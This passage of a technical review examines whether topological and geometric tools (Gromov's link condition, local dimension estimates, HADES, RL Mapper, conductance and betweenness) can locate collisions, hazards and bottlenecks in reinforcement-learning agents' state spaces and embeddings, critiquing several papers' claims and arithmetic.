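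The theorems connect a hole to danger, but they don't provide a hazard detector, because the obstacle must be known in advance and the dangerous states lie on a line in front of the hole rather than all around it. They also don't apply directly to an agent that chooses among a few discrete actions, as in a gridworld, because it can already jump from one action to another.

### Collisions as a defect of curvature

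When several agents share a grid, the danger may be another agent, which moves. Burns and Tang (2023), in *Detecting Danger in Gridworlds Using Gromov’s Link Condition*, studied this case with a different geometric tool. They treat each arrangement of the agents as a single state and build a shape called the state complex from the rules of the grid:

- Each arrangement is a point.
- Each legal move is an edge between two points.
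- Two moves commute if they involve no cell in common, so that the agents can make them in either order with the same result. The four edges then bound a filled square.
- Three moves that all commute with one another give a solid cube, and larger sets give cubes of higher dimension.

Abrams, Ghrist and Peterson introduced this construction. In their version, a single agent walking round a 2×2 block of empty floor traces a loop of four edges with nothing inside, so an empty 5×5 room with one agent has 16 spurious holes, one for each 2×2 block. Burns and Tang's only change was to fill each of these loops with an extra square, which they call a dance. The remaining loops reflect real obstacles or agents circling one another.

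Gromov's Link Condition is a test of the complex at one point. It uses a shape called the link, which has a node for each move available at that point. An edge joins two nodes if their moves span a square, a triangle fills in three nodes if their moves span a cube, and larger sets follow the same pattern. The condition holds if every set of nodes that are all joined in pairs is also filled in. If it holds at every point, the complex has no positive curvature, meaning that nothing in it bulges like the corner of a box.

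The smallest failure occurs in a room two rows high and three columns wide. Agent A is in the bottom left cell and agent B is in the top right, a knight's move apart. A can go right or up, and B can go left or down. Each of A's moves commutes with each of B's, giving four squares. A can also dance in the left half of the room and B in the right half, giving two more. These six squares join every pair of the four moves, so the link has four triangles to check.

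| Three moves | Is there a cube? |
|---|---|
| A right, A up, B down | Yes |
| B left, B down, A up | Yes |
| A right, A up, B left | No: both agents would end in the top middle cell |
| B left, B down, A right | No: both agents would end in the bottom middle cell |

Each pair of moves is compatible, but two of the triples would put both agents in the same cell. The complex doesn't contain that arrangement, so the cubes for those two triples are missing and the link has two empty triangles. Of the 15 ways to place two interchangeable agents in this room, only this placement and its mirror image fail the test.

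For grids that contain only agents and floor, Burns and Tang prove that if an arrangement fails, some pair of agents is either a knight's move or two diagonal steps apart. In both cases, the agents are close enough to collide if one or both turn a corner.

The theorem doesn't hold in the other direction. If two agents stand in a corridor with one free cell between them, both can step into that cell at once, yet the arrangement passes. Their moves towards each other don't commute, so there is no square, and without the square no empty triangle can form. An arrangement with two agents on diagonally adjacent cells also passes, though they can collide in one step. In the 2×3 room, all six arrangements that allow an immediate collision pass. Burns and Tang write in their abstract that failures in agent-only grids occur "exactly where undesirable or dangerous states appear", which is too strong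 if an imminent collision counts as dangerous.

They also ran the test by computer on a 3×3 room. With two agents, 78% of the 36 arrangements passed, and with three agents, 62% of 84 passed. They counted 32 failures for two agents and 184 for three, since one arrangement can fail in several ways. The two-agent percentage means that eight arrangements failed, which is also the number of ways to place two agents a knight's move apart in that room. Under the paper's definitions, agents in opposite corners should fail too, because both of their dances use the centre cell. The percentages therefore seem to count only missing three-dimensional cubes. If the opposite-corner arrangements were also counted as failures, 72% of the two-agent arrangements would pass.

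These failures are not the kind of hole that persistent homology measures. In the 2×3 example, three squares meet at the failing arrangement like three faces at the corner of a box. Their angles add up to 270 degrees instead of 360, so the surface bulges there. The box's other three faces are missing because they would all include the impossible arrangement. The three remaining squares form a bent sheet, which by itself surrounds neither a loop nor a cavity.

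Because the defect is local, the test can assess each arrangement individually, unlike a search for holes. But the test requires the exact rules of movement, and a program with those rules could also find the immediate collisions by looking two moves ahead. Burns and Tang present the work as a proof of concept, and its main contribution is the link between geometry and safety rather than a better collision check.

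Ordinary persistent homology can also help predict collisions, though not by detecting holes. In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of robots crossing between opposite targets. They summarised the robots' positions by the persistent entropy of the H0 bars, which reflects how the robots cluster, and trained classifiers to separate runs with collisions from runs without. The classifiers were more accurate than methods without topological features, but they needed labelled collisions for training. They also classified whole simulations, so they couldn't identify the state in which a robot should have stopped.

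### Would either signal survive in an agent's embeddings?

A persistent hole survives only if the agent visits states all around the region and its encoder keeps those states apart without too much distortion. The hole around a single lava cell has a bar from 1 to 2, so by the earlier argument it is certain to survive only if the encoder stretches or shrinks every distance by a factor of less than √2 (about 1.41). That is a strict requirement for a network that wasn't trained to preserve distances. Training could also remove the hole as part of learning the task, since the classifiers that Naitzat and colleagues studied learned to separate two classes by simplifying their shapes.

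Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in rats. Place cells are neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. *Through synapses to spatial memory maps* (2018) gives the example of an arena one metre square with a hole in the middle. If the place fields cover the arena, the pattern of overlaps between them has the same pieces and holes as the arena itself. This follows from the nerve theorem, which also underlies Mapper, and requires the same condition on the overlaps. *Topology of cognitive maps* (2022) also treats each obstacle as a hole and tries to recover the number of obstacles from the cells' activity.

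Ordinary training does not give an agent's hidden units such compact fields. A unit that responds in two distant rooms could join parts of the map that don't touch, which might hide a hole or create one. An analyst who knows the agent's true positions can check for this by plotting where each unit is active.

Even an accurate internal representation can contain loops that have nothing to do with obstacles. *Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data* (2015) explains that place cell firing should reveal whether a box contains an impassable column. It adds that head direction also produces a detectable loop, because an animal that keeps turning ends up facing the way it started. A gridworld agent that can turn on the spot might produce the same loop in an empty room.

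Gromov's condition depends on moves, not distances, which raises a different difficulty. If the encoder gives each arrangement of agents its own vector, an analyst who knows the moves can rebuild the state complex from the vectors, but the embeddings add nothing because the rules alone give the same results. Without the rules, the analyst would have to learn from recorded transitions which moves are possible and which pairs commute. This is harder if the network has memory, because it may give the same arrangement different vectors depending on which agent moved first. Estimating curvature from distances between embeddings isn't a safe substitute, because an encoder can flatten a corner or bend a flat surface without merging any states.

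A useful experiment would train agents in pairs of grids that differ only in whether the central cell is lava or wall, record the same visited positions in both, and check whether the embeddings differ in shape. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no such experiment and no published test of Gromov's condition on learned embeddings. Burns and Tang wrote that they were investigating how their complexes map onto what networks learn. The closest follow-up is a short talk by Burns, *Topology and geometry of gridworld dynamics in learned representations*, at a 2022 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. The talk's listing has no abstract.

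## Does local dimension change where an agent faces danger or a choice?

Local dimension, unlike a hole, describes a single state. Researchers have measured it in the hidden activations of agents trained on a coin-collecting game with harmful spotlights and on a gridworld with a forbidden square.

### Counting neighbours

Suppose an agent's embeddings are spread evenly over a flat sheet. Doubling the radius of a circle gives it four times the area, so it contains about four times as many embeddings. Along a line the number would only double, and in a solid block it would grow eightfold. In n dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius r grows like r to the power n:

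N(r) ≈ C rⁿ, so log N(r) ≈ log C + n log r.

The volume growth transform of a point is the curve of log N(r) against log r, and its slope estimates the local dimension n. The simplest estimate, which Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, uses two radii:

n ≈ (log N(r₂) − log N(r₁)) / (log r₂ − log r₁).

If a point has 10 neighbours within radius 1 and 40 within radius 2, its estimated local dimension is log 4 / log 2 = 2. Curry and colleagues use more of the data. They plot log i against the logarithm of the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, and fit a straight line by least squares.

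The estimate depends heavily on the range of distances used. A small neighbourhood contains few points, so the estimate is unstable, while a large one includes distant parts of the cloud that may have a different shape. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) calls this trade-off the main practical obstacle to measuring local dimension.

### When the slope rises again

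A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point, and a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Near any point of a smooth manifold, the growth curve starts as a straight line whose slope is that dimension.

Noise can make the slope fall at larger radii. A sheet of felt, for example, is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger ones, so its slope drops from 3 to 2. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) proved in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that in fibre bundles, a class of spaces that includes this case, the slope can only fall as the radius grows, provided the radius stays below the reach. If the slope rises within that range, the data don't fit a manifold, even one thickened by noise.

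A stratified space can easily produce a rise. One example is a state in a long grid corridor that opens into a large room, with four more corridor cells between the state and the room. The second column of this table gives the number of neighbours that state has in the true state space, using straight-line distance.

| Radius | Corridor with no room | Corridor leading to a room | Corridor with no room, one end visited ten times as often |
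|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 44 | 52 |
| Slope from 4 to 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

When the circle reaches the room, the slope jumps from 1 to 2.5, which is higher than the dimension of either the corridor or the room. A high slope can therefore come from a crowded region nearby rather than from data spreading in many directions at the point itself.

The last column has no room, but the agent visits the cells more than four steps away in one direction ten times as often as the others, and the slope rises even more. The method assumes that points are spread evenly, which an agent's visits rarely are. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that uneven sampling increased the bias of every estimator it tested.

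Sharp curvature can also make the slope rise. On a tightly rolled sheet, this happens when the circle reaches the next layer. Robinson and colleagues therefore warn that their test can reject the hypothesis that a space is smooth and gently curved, but can't establish what the space is instead. Only 68 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 failed the test for a manifold, and at most 19 failed the test for a fibre bundle.

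Curry and colleagues prove that for any growth curve made of rising straight segments with whole-number slopes, followed by a flat one, there is a stratified space that reproduces it. Stratified spaces are therefore flexible enough to describe the data, but a growth curve of this kind could never count against the stratified hypothesis, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

### The two-coin game

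Curry and colleagues adapted a game called Searing Spotlights from *Memory Gym* (2023), a set of environments that test an agent's memory. In the original, the agent sees a coin in a lit room, the lights go out, and it must reach the coin from memory while avoiding moving spotlights. Their version has two coins of different colours, and both the coins and the agent stay visible. The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting a coin, loses 0.005 for each step, and loses a further 0.05 and some health for each step in a spotlight.

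The agent receives 84-by-84-pixel colour images. Its transformer network can combine the current image with information from up to 16 earlier steps. The team trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They then recorded 250 runs of about 18 steps each and measured local dimension in the first transformer block.

The estimates of local dimension depended on how the neighbours were chosen. Neighbours at distances between 40 and 60 gave estimates from 6 to 45, and some embeddings had too few neighbours for any estimate. Using the 50th to the 90th nearest neighbour instead gave estimates that were almost all between 6 and 21. The second method was adopted because the growth curves looked straightest in that range. The resulting estimates formed four clusters, at 6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21.

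These differences are estimated from small changes in distance. To raise the count from 50 to 90, the radius must grow by about 10% if the local dimension is 6, and by about 3% if the dimension is 21. Even with ideal sampling, 40 distances determine the dimension only to within about 16%, so the estimate for a true value of 10 would often be below 9 or above 11. The contrast between the lowest and highest clusters is therefore much more reliable than the boundaries between neighbouring ones.

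The team looked at 20 random frames from each cluster. The low-dimensional frames mostly came from the start of a run, when the lights were still on or had just dimmed and there were few spotlights. The high-dimensional frames often had many spotlights. The team also plotted growth curves for eight embeddings, two from each cluster. In four, the slope fell and then rose, which they took as evidence of a stratified space. They judged this from the plots and did not report a significance test like the one Robinson and colleagues used.

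They then followed local dimension through two runs. In one, it peaked at step 12, when a second spotlight was entering the frame and the agent could either continue towards a coin or retreat. It rose again at step 15, when the agent briefly turned away before collecting the coin at step 16. At step 9 of the other run, the agent had just collected its first coin and was facing away from the second as a spotlight approached. Local dimension fell once the agent headed for the second coin, peaked at step 13 with four spotlights in view, and fell again when two of them merged.

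Curry and colleagues suggest that local dimension rises when the agent nears a goal, its surroundings become more complex, or it is unsure what to do. They conjecture that each stratum corresponds to a different course of action and that dimension rises where strata meet.

Public descriptions of the work were more confident. *UAlbany Researchers Reveal Geometry Behind How AI Agents Learn* (Parker, 2026) quotes Cox, a co-author of the paper, as saying that the jumps "reflect moments of uncertainty". Curry adds that the geometry spikes when the model is "confused or exploring options".

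### Danger, reward or a crowded picture?

A warning signal has to respond to danger more than to other things. In this game, dimension also spiked around rewards, so an alarm based on it would go off when the agent succeeded. The spotlights also posed little danger. Under the paper's settings, the agent starts with 10 units of health and loses 0.05 per step in a spotlight, so it would take 200 steps in the light to kill it, while a typical run lasts 18. Spending an entire run in the light would reduce its reward by 0.9, less than the value of one coin.

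The interpretation of the spikes is based on two runs out of 250. In an 18-step run that ends with the second coin, five steps are within one step of a coin being collected, so a randomly timed spike would have a 28% chance of falling on one of them. Almost any frame can also be given a plausible explanation, because there is usually a coin to approach, a spotlight to avoid or a turn that looks like hesitation. Counting how often spikes coincide with each kind of event in all 250 runs would be much more convincing.

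Visual complexity could explain much of the pattern, even if danger and choice have no effect. A spotlight's appearance depends on at least three numbers (horizontal position, vertical position and radius), and the agent's position adds two more. Frames with one spotlight can therefore vary in at least five ways, and frames with four spotlights in at least 14, whether or not spotlights are harmful. If the encoder just preserves what is in the picture, local dimension should rise with the number of spotlights and fall when two merge.

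Studies of ordinary images support this explanation. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to estimate the local dimension of images. On four datasets, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with the size of each image as a compressed PNG file, a rough measure of visual complexity. *LIDL* (2022) also found higher local dimension in images that looked more complex. But in Kamkari and colleagues' tests, two estimators based on neighbouring points had much weaker correlations, from about zero to 0.44. The volume growth transform is also based on neighbouring points, so visual complexity may explain less of the pattern in the coin game than these studies suggest.

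Time is another possible explanation. Early and late embeddings could differ in dimension just because the lights dim during the first few steps and the network has more history to draw on as a run continues.

The spikes near coins may also come from uneven sampling. The agent starts each run at a random position, but the coins are always in the same two places, so successful runs converge on them. If the embeddings are crowded there too, a state just before a coin is like the corridor state beside the busy end in the table, and its slope would rise even if the number of directions stayed the same.

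Several controls could separate these explanations:

- To test for danger, train some agents with harmful spotlights and others with harmless ones, using several random seeds for each. Then give all the networks the same recorded frames. Since the pictures are identical, a consistent difference between the groups couldn't come from visual complexity.
- To test for indecision, compare frames with the same number of spotlights at the same step, and check whether dimension rises with the entropy of the policy. The formula is the same as for persistent entropy, with the probabilities of the actions in place of the bars' shares, so the entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly torn between two actions.
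- To test whether training matters at all, measure local dimension in the raw images and in an untrained network. If the same spikes appear there, they don't reflect anything the agent learned.

The entropy test would take little extra computation, because the network already computes the action probabilities at every step. Curry and colleagues suggest that local dimension may be correlated with entropy, but they don't report the entropy values.

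### Rules as rewards

In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon studied agents whose rewards come from rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what should happen over time. In their first game, the agent must be in a green square at some point between steps 92 and 165. The second game adds the rule that it must never enter a red square.

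The reward is the rule's robustness, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies the rule. "At some point" takes the best margin over the period, "never" takes the worst, and "and" takes the smaller of the two results. If the agent gets 2 units inside the green square and never comes closer than 0.5 units to the red one, the robustness is min(2, 0.5) = 0.5. The agent receives this score, rescaled to between −1 and 1, only at the end of the run.

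For each game, Curry and Speranzon recorded 250 runs of 194 steps, which gave 48,500 embeddings with 256 dimensions. They took these from an early layer, where the network turns visual features into the vectors that the transformer processes. Only about 7,600 of the embeddings were distinct in the first game and 12,000 in the second.

They smoothed each growth curve and took its derivative, which shows how the slope changes with scale, instead of reducing the curve to one number. They first tried this signature, called VGT-dot, on simulated positions in a room with a winding corridor attached. For a point in the middle of the corridor, the slope started at 1 and rose when the circle around the point reached a radius of about 0.3 and began to include the room. For a point in the centre of the room, the slope was 2.

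At the junction, the slope was also close to 2. A circle centred there contains half a disc of the room, whose area still grows with the square of the radius, and the corridor adds very little. An estimate of local dimension therefore does not distinguish the junction from the rest of the room. Curry and Speranzon acknowledge that dimension estimates can miss points where two pieces meet. They also show that standard estimators disagree even on this simple shape, and advise treating the absolute values with care.

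The signature gave more informative clusters than an older method based on local dimension. For example, the older method missed the neck of a simulated hourglass. But Curry and Speranzon say that VGT-dot locates boundaries and junctions only roughly.

### Looking for junctions directly

For a more precise test, they turned to HADES, an algorithm from Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2023), in *HADES*. It looks for singularities, the points around which a space doesn't resemble flat space of any dimension. For each point, it does the following:

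1. It collects the neighbours within a chosen radius.
2. It finds the few directions that account for most of their variation and projects the neighbours onto them.
3. It measures how far the projected points are from a uniform sample of a flat disc (or a ball, in higher dimensions).
4. It calculates a p-value, the probability that a real uniform sample of the same size would differ from the disc at least as much.

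At the junction between a room and a corridor, the neighbours form half a disc with a thin tail, so the p-value should be low. The possible shapes of the molecule cyclo-octane form two surfaces that meet along two circles, and HADES correctly found these circles in the data.

HADES is used in cases that its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover. Lim and colleagues prove that it separates points near a crossing from points far from it when two smooth manifolds of the same dimension cross at an angle and the sample is uniform and large enough. The theorem doesn't cover a room and a corridor, because they have different dimensions. HADES also flags the edges of a space and regions with uneven density, without identifying which kind of irregularity it has found. On photographs of clothing, it gave its highest scores to unusual items.

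Curry and Speranzon reduced the embeddings from the first game to 100 dimensions and ran HADES on them. In a three-dimensional projection, the embeddings formed two clouds joined by a neck, and many of the points that HADES flagged were at the neck. VGT-dot, which they computed in the original 256 dimensions, also changed symmetrically on either side of the neck. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods measure different things. HADES also flagged a group of points from late in the runs, but these may only be the edge of the cloud.

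Curry and Speranzon interpret the neck as a point the agent must pass through to win. But the two clouds correspond to a visible change in the picture. The green square is drawn as an outline until step 92, filled in while the rule is active, and then outlined again. Every run goes through these changes, including runs that fail. The network's input includes the ten most recent frames, so for several steps after each change it contains both filled and outlined squares. That mixture alone could produce a neck. Randomising when the square fills, or removing the earlier frames from the input, would test this.

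The result also provides little evidence about danger, because the first game's rule doesn't involve a hazard. HADES ran out of memory on the second game, which has the red square, and Curry and Speranzon relied on VGT-dot instead. They found a similar hourglass, again divided by whether the green square was filled. They call their evidence for a stratified space in that game weaker, and they don't report how the growth curves behave near the red square.

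## Can topological tools find bottlenecks, and are bottlenecks unsafe?

Curry and Speranzon found a neck, a region with few points, between two clouds of embeddings. It resembles a bottleneck, but bottlenecks depend on how an agent moves, so the standard measures use the graph of the agent's moves rather than distances between points.

### Measuring a doorway

Suppose a wall one cell thick separates two 5×5 rooms, and its only gap is a doorway cell in the middle. This world has 51 true states. Connecting each pair of cells one move apart gives a graph with 82 edges, 40 in each room and two at the doorway.

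Conductance measures how easily paths leave a set of states. If vol(S) is the number of edges at each state in S, added up over all of S, then

φ(S) = (edges leaving S) / min(vol(S), vol(all other states)).

One edge leaves the left room. The room's volume is 2 × 40 + 1 = 81 and the rest of the graph has a volume of 83, so the conductance is 1/81. If the whole wall were open floor, the same five columns would have a conductance of 5/85, or 1/17.

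Betweenness measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, use a weighted form of

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ,

where the sum runs over pairs of other states s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between them, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Counting each pair once, the doorway scores 25 × 25 = 625, because every path between the rooms uses it. A corner far from the doorway scores less than 3. The cells on either side of the doorway score about 646, slightly more than the doorway itself, because they also lie on some paths within their own rooms. Şimşek and Barto found the same pattern in their own two-room world, so a program that looks for peaks in betweenness would pick the cells beside the door.

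The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of adjacent states and D has each state's number of edges on its diagonal. Its second eigenvector gives every state a number. Among all vectors of length 1 whose entries sum to zero, it is the one that makes neighbouring states' numbers most alike. In the example, the numbers are positive in one room, negative in the other and 0 at the doorway. The matching eigenvalue, λ₂, shows whether there is a bottleneck. For a normalised Laplacian, the lowest conductance φ of any set of states satisfies Cheeger's inequality, λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂). In the example φ is 1/81, so λ₂ is at most 2/81, or about 0.025.

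### What distances miss

Ordinary persistent homology barely detects the doorway. Every cell is 1 away from another cell, so all 50 finite H0 bars end at 1, just as they would in one large open room. In H1, the wall produces two bars from 2 to √5, because the rooms face each other across a gap of 2 above and below the doorway. These bars have length of about 0.24, shorter than the 32 bars of length 0.41 produced by the grid spacing.

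One remedy is to add cells in order of how often the agent visits them, from most to least, instead of by distance. A random walker visits each cell in proportion to its number of neighbours, which is 4 in the interior and beside the doorway, 3 along the walls, and 2 at the corners and in the doorway. The two rooms therefore start as separate pieces at level 4 and join only at level 2, when the doorway enters, so H0 has a long bar for the second room. But if a trained agent starts every run in the left room and ends at a goal in the right one, the doorway is among the most visited cells, and the rooms never appear as separate pieces. Filtering embeddings by their local density has the same weakness.

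Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares where random walkers would go from two neighbouring states. *Adaptive Graph Rewiring to Mitigate Over-Squashing in Mesh-Based GNNs for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) gives the formula

κ(i, j) = 1 − W₁(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) / d(i, j),

where d is the number of steps between the states, Pᵢ is the distribution of a walker one step after leaving i, and W₁ is the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. From the cell beside the doorway, the walker goes to one of four cells with probability ¼ each. From the doorway, it goes left or right with probability ½ each. Turning the first distribution into the second moves ¾ of the probability one step and ¼ of it three steps, so W₁ = 1.5 and κ = −0.5. The four edges that run along the wall from the cells beside the doorway have a curvature of −⅓, and all the others have 0.

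*A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) describes negatively curved edges as structural bottlenecks that separate dense regions. A variant of *TopoExplore* gives a bonus to cells whose edges have negative curvature on average, which raised its median speed-up over Go-Explore from 1.33 to 1.97 times. But curvature is local, so it can miss part of a bottleneck. In a long, one-cell-wide corridor between two rooms, the edges at each end have negative curvature, but those in the middle have a curvature of 0, even though every path between the rooms uses them.

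Effective resistance takes the whole graph into account. If each edge is a 1-ohm resistor, the resistance across a doorway edge is 1 ohm, because current has no other route. Within a room, the resistance between neighbouring cells averages 0.6 and never exceeds 0.75. With effective resistance as the distance, H0 finds the doorway because the bars within the rooms end by 0.75 and the last two end at 1. Multiplying these resistances by the graph's volume, 164, gives the average length of a random walker's round trip, which is 164 steps across a doorway edge and about 98 between neighbours in a room.

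Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to approximate this distance from recorded moves. They divided each Laplacian eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, which makes squared distances proportional to round-trip times if all the eigenvectors are kept. These networks are not part of an agent's policy. In two gridworlds and two continuous mazes, the team labelled the 20% of states with the smallest total distance from all other states as bottlenecks, and judged the results by eye. That criterion measures how central a state is, not how narrow the passage is, so it would also mark the middle of an empty room. The method also assumes that the agent can reverse every move, so it excludes irreversible moves such as falling off a cliff.

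Mapper can show the doorway if its lens separates the rooms. With the second eigenvector as the lens and suitable intervals, the graph is a chain of three nodes with 25, 3 and 25 cells, and the small node contains the doorway and the cells beside it. But the eigenvector already locates the doorway, so Mapper only displays the result. With vertical position as the lens, Mapper can group the doorway into a node of 31 cells, where it no longer stands out.

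An analyst could apply these graph measures to an agent's hidden activations by grouping similar activations into nodes and keeping the recorded moves as edges. But if the encoder represented the two rooms the same way, the graph would show a single room with the doorway as a dead end.

### RL Mapper

*Topological Visualization Method for Understanding the Landscape of Value Functions* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 2020) adapts Mapper into a program called RL Mapper, which shows what an agent has learned. RL Mapper uses each state's value as the lens and divides the range of values into equal intervals that don't overlap. States in the same interval form one node if recorded moves connect them, and two nodes get an edge if the agent can move between them. The method doesn't need a distance between states, and the user chooses only the number of intervals. The convergence theorems for Mapper don't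 cover RL Mapper, because they assume overlapping intervals and clustering by distance.

In the two path-finding experiments, an agent moved through a 21×21 grid with walls. It used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state, without a neural network. In one experiment, reaching a goal ended the episode with a reward of 30, 50 or 1,000, and several other cells carried a penalty of 500. After 10,000 episodes, RL Mapper reduced the 441 states to 19 nodes and labelled each one with its value interval followed by a serial number.

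The agent's route to the goal worth 1,000 went from node 2-1 through 3-3 and 4-1 to 10-1. The graph showed another route to the same goal, from 4-1 to 3-1 and then straight to 7-2 or 8-2. The agent did not take it because the average value falls from 337 to 270 between 4-1 and 3-1, and the agent moves towards higher values.

Values fall along any path that leads away from the best one, so that drop doesn't show what was wrong with the other route. The jump after it is more informative. Node 7-2 has an average value of 685 and the discount factor was 0.95, so if entering it carried no penalty, a neighbouring state would have a value of about 0.95 × 685 = 651. States in 3-1 have less than half that value, so entering 7-2 must carry a penalty, presumably from the cells with a penalty of 500. A large jump in value across a single move could therefore help locate a hazard, whether or not the passage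 is narrow.

In the other experiment, the goals were worth 30, 50 and 100, and the penalty cells cost 40. The agent settled for the goal worth 30, and the graph showed a dip in value on the way to the better goals. A designer could see from this dip that the penalties were deterring the agent.

The graphs can mislead in a way that matters for safety. States that end an episode kept a value of about 1 because the agent never acted from them, so the goal worth 1,000 appears among the lowest-valued nodes. Lava that ended the episode would look the same, and only the values of its neighbours would distinguish it from a goal.

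The taxi task has two variables for the taxi's position, one for the passenger's status and one for the destination. The graph had 88 nodes after 5,000 episodes and 46 after 10,000, which Nakamura and Shibuya attribute to values becoming smoother with learning. The graph separated into four groups, one for each destination. In each group, three routes from the passenger's possible waiting places joined before reaching the high-value nodes. Picking up the passenger is a bottleneck in these groups, and the graph shows it without a map.

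The tasks were small, with 441 and 404 true states, and Nakamura and Shibuya interpreted the graphs but did not test whether they helped anyone find a fault. Deep agents would be harder to analyze this way because they rarely receive exactly the same input twice, so each recorded run could form its own chain of nodes. Joining the chains would require a rule for which states count as the same, which would bring back the choice of distance that RL Mapper avoids.

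### Bottlenecks as subgoals

Researchers first looked for bottlenecks to speed up learning. An agent that can reliably reach a doorway can explore the next room more easily, so the doorway makes a good subgoal. In *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002), an agent built a graph of its past moves and found the lowest-weight set of edges whose removal would separate two states. It then learned a routine for reaching the states at that cut. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2005) reduced the computation by partitioning small graphs built from recent experience.

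This local method doesn't extend well to several agents. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that the method found a bottleneck clearly with one agent and faintly with two, but not with three, probably because the doorway is no longer a single state. With two agents in the two-room example, one can be in the doorway while the other is in any of 50 cells.

Betweenness can find bottlenecks that cuts miss. In one of Şimşek and Barto's gridworlds, most moves carried a penalty of 0.001, but moves from darker squares carried a penalty of 0.1. The agent could cross the dark squares, so the graph had no narrow passage, and the older methods found almost no subgoals. But the paths with the lowest total penalty converged on two gaps between the dark squares, where betweenness peaked. If the higher penalty represents danger, these bottlenecks are the safe places to cross.

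*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) introduced eigenoptions, which are routines learned by rewarding an agent for moving in the direction in which a Laplacian eigenvector increases. In a four-room world, the first eigenoptions led from room to room, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. Routines that led only to doorways slowed random exploration, because the agent kept moving between doorways and seldom reached the corners. So finding a bottleneck isn't always enough, even for exploration.

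### When a doorway is dangerous

None of these measures depends on what happens if the agent makes a mistake. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, point out that bottleneck methods can select states where the agent can go back after a wrong step. Karino et al. instead look for critical states, where the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. They measure how critical a state s is by the variance, across equally weighted actions, of Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in that state.

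The two-room example shows the difference. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and lies in a far corner of the right room, seven steps from the doorway, and the discount factor is 0.99. The cells above and below the doorway are wall in one version and lava in the other, and entering lava ends the episode with a reward of −1.

| Action in the doorway | Q with walls | Q with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the goal | 0.94 | 0.94 |
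| Left, back into the first room | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Up or down | 0.93 | −1 |
| Variance over the four actions | 0.00004 | 0.93 |

A trained agent that avoids the lava visits the same 51 cells and makes the same moves in both versions, so the conductance, betweenness, curvature and effective resistance computed from those moves are identical. The variance, however, differs by a factor of about 20,000.

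Karino and colleagues tested their measure in a similar maze of 121 cells, with cliffs filling the centre column except for one gap. The variance was highest in the gap, which is both a bottleneck and dangerous. When the agent usually took the action it estimated to be best in the 10% of states with the highest variance, it learned the shortest path in 68% fewer steps on average. The measure would also flag a cell beside a cliff at the edge of a room, even though that cell isn't a bottleneck. But the measure relies on the agent's own estimates, and an agent that has never stepped off the cliff may have a poor estimate of what would happen if it did.

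A bottleneck can still matter for safety, because a hazard there affects many trips. In the two-room world, the doorway lies between 625 of the 1,225 pairs of other cells, so a fault there could disrupt about half of all possible trips. The doorway is therefore a sensible place to check, though its position doesn't make a fault more likely.

### Bottlenecks that are only frequent failures

*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate apps and websites, uses "bottleneck" in a different sense. The team used a vision-language model to group screens that serve the same purpose, then built a graph of the moves between these groups. Across eight agents and six apps or websites, 60.4% of failures occurred in 20% of the states, which the study calls bottleneck states.

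The study ranks these states by how many failures occur there. In a second experiment, it gave agents extra guidance when a screen resembled a state with an error rate above 0.6. Neither criterion measures whether paths must pass through a state, so the selected states are places where agents often fail but not necessarily bottlenecks.

The concentration is also less striking than it sounds. The graphs had 7 to 17 states, so 20% means roughly one to three of them. In the three cases for which Zhang and colleagues give visit figures, agents spent an average of 52% of their steps in the most visited quarter of states. If every step were equally likely to fail, that quarter would also have about 52% of the failures. The study's significance test compares the failures with an even spread across states, so unequal visits alone would be enough to produce a significant result.

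The guidance experiment is better evidence that the flagged states cause difficulty. Guidance at those states raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points, while guidance everywhere lowered it by 3.2. When the team built the graph from two thirds of the runs and tested on the rest, the gain was 1.88 points, so knowing where an agent has failed before helps somewhat on new runs of the same tasks.

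The types of failure suggest that many of these states are not narrow passages. The largest category, 28.7% of failures, occurred at or near the end of a task, when the agent misjudged whether it had finished. A final screen has few or no onward paths, so its betweenness should be low. A direct test using Zhang and colleagues' graphs would compare each state's betweenness with its error rate, after accounting for the number of visits.

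## Can the topology of an agent's dynamics predict failure?

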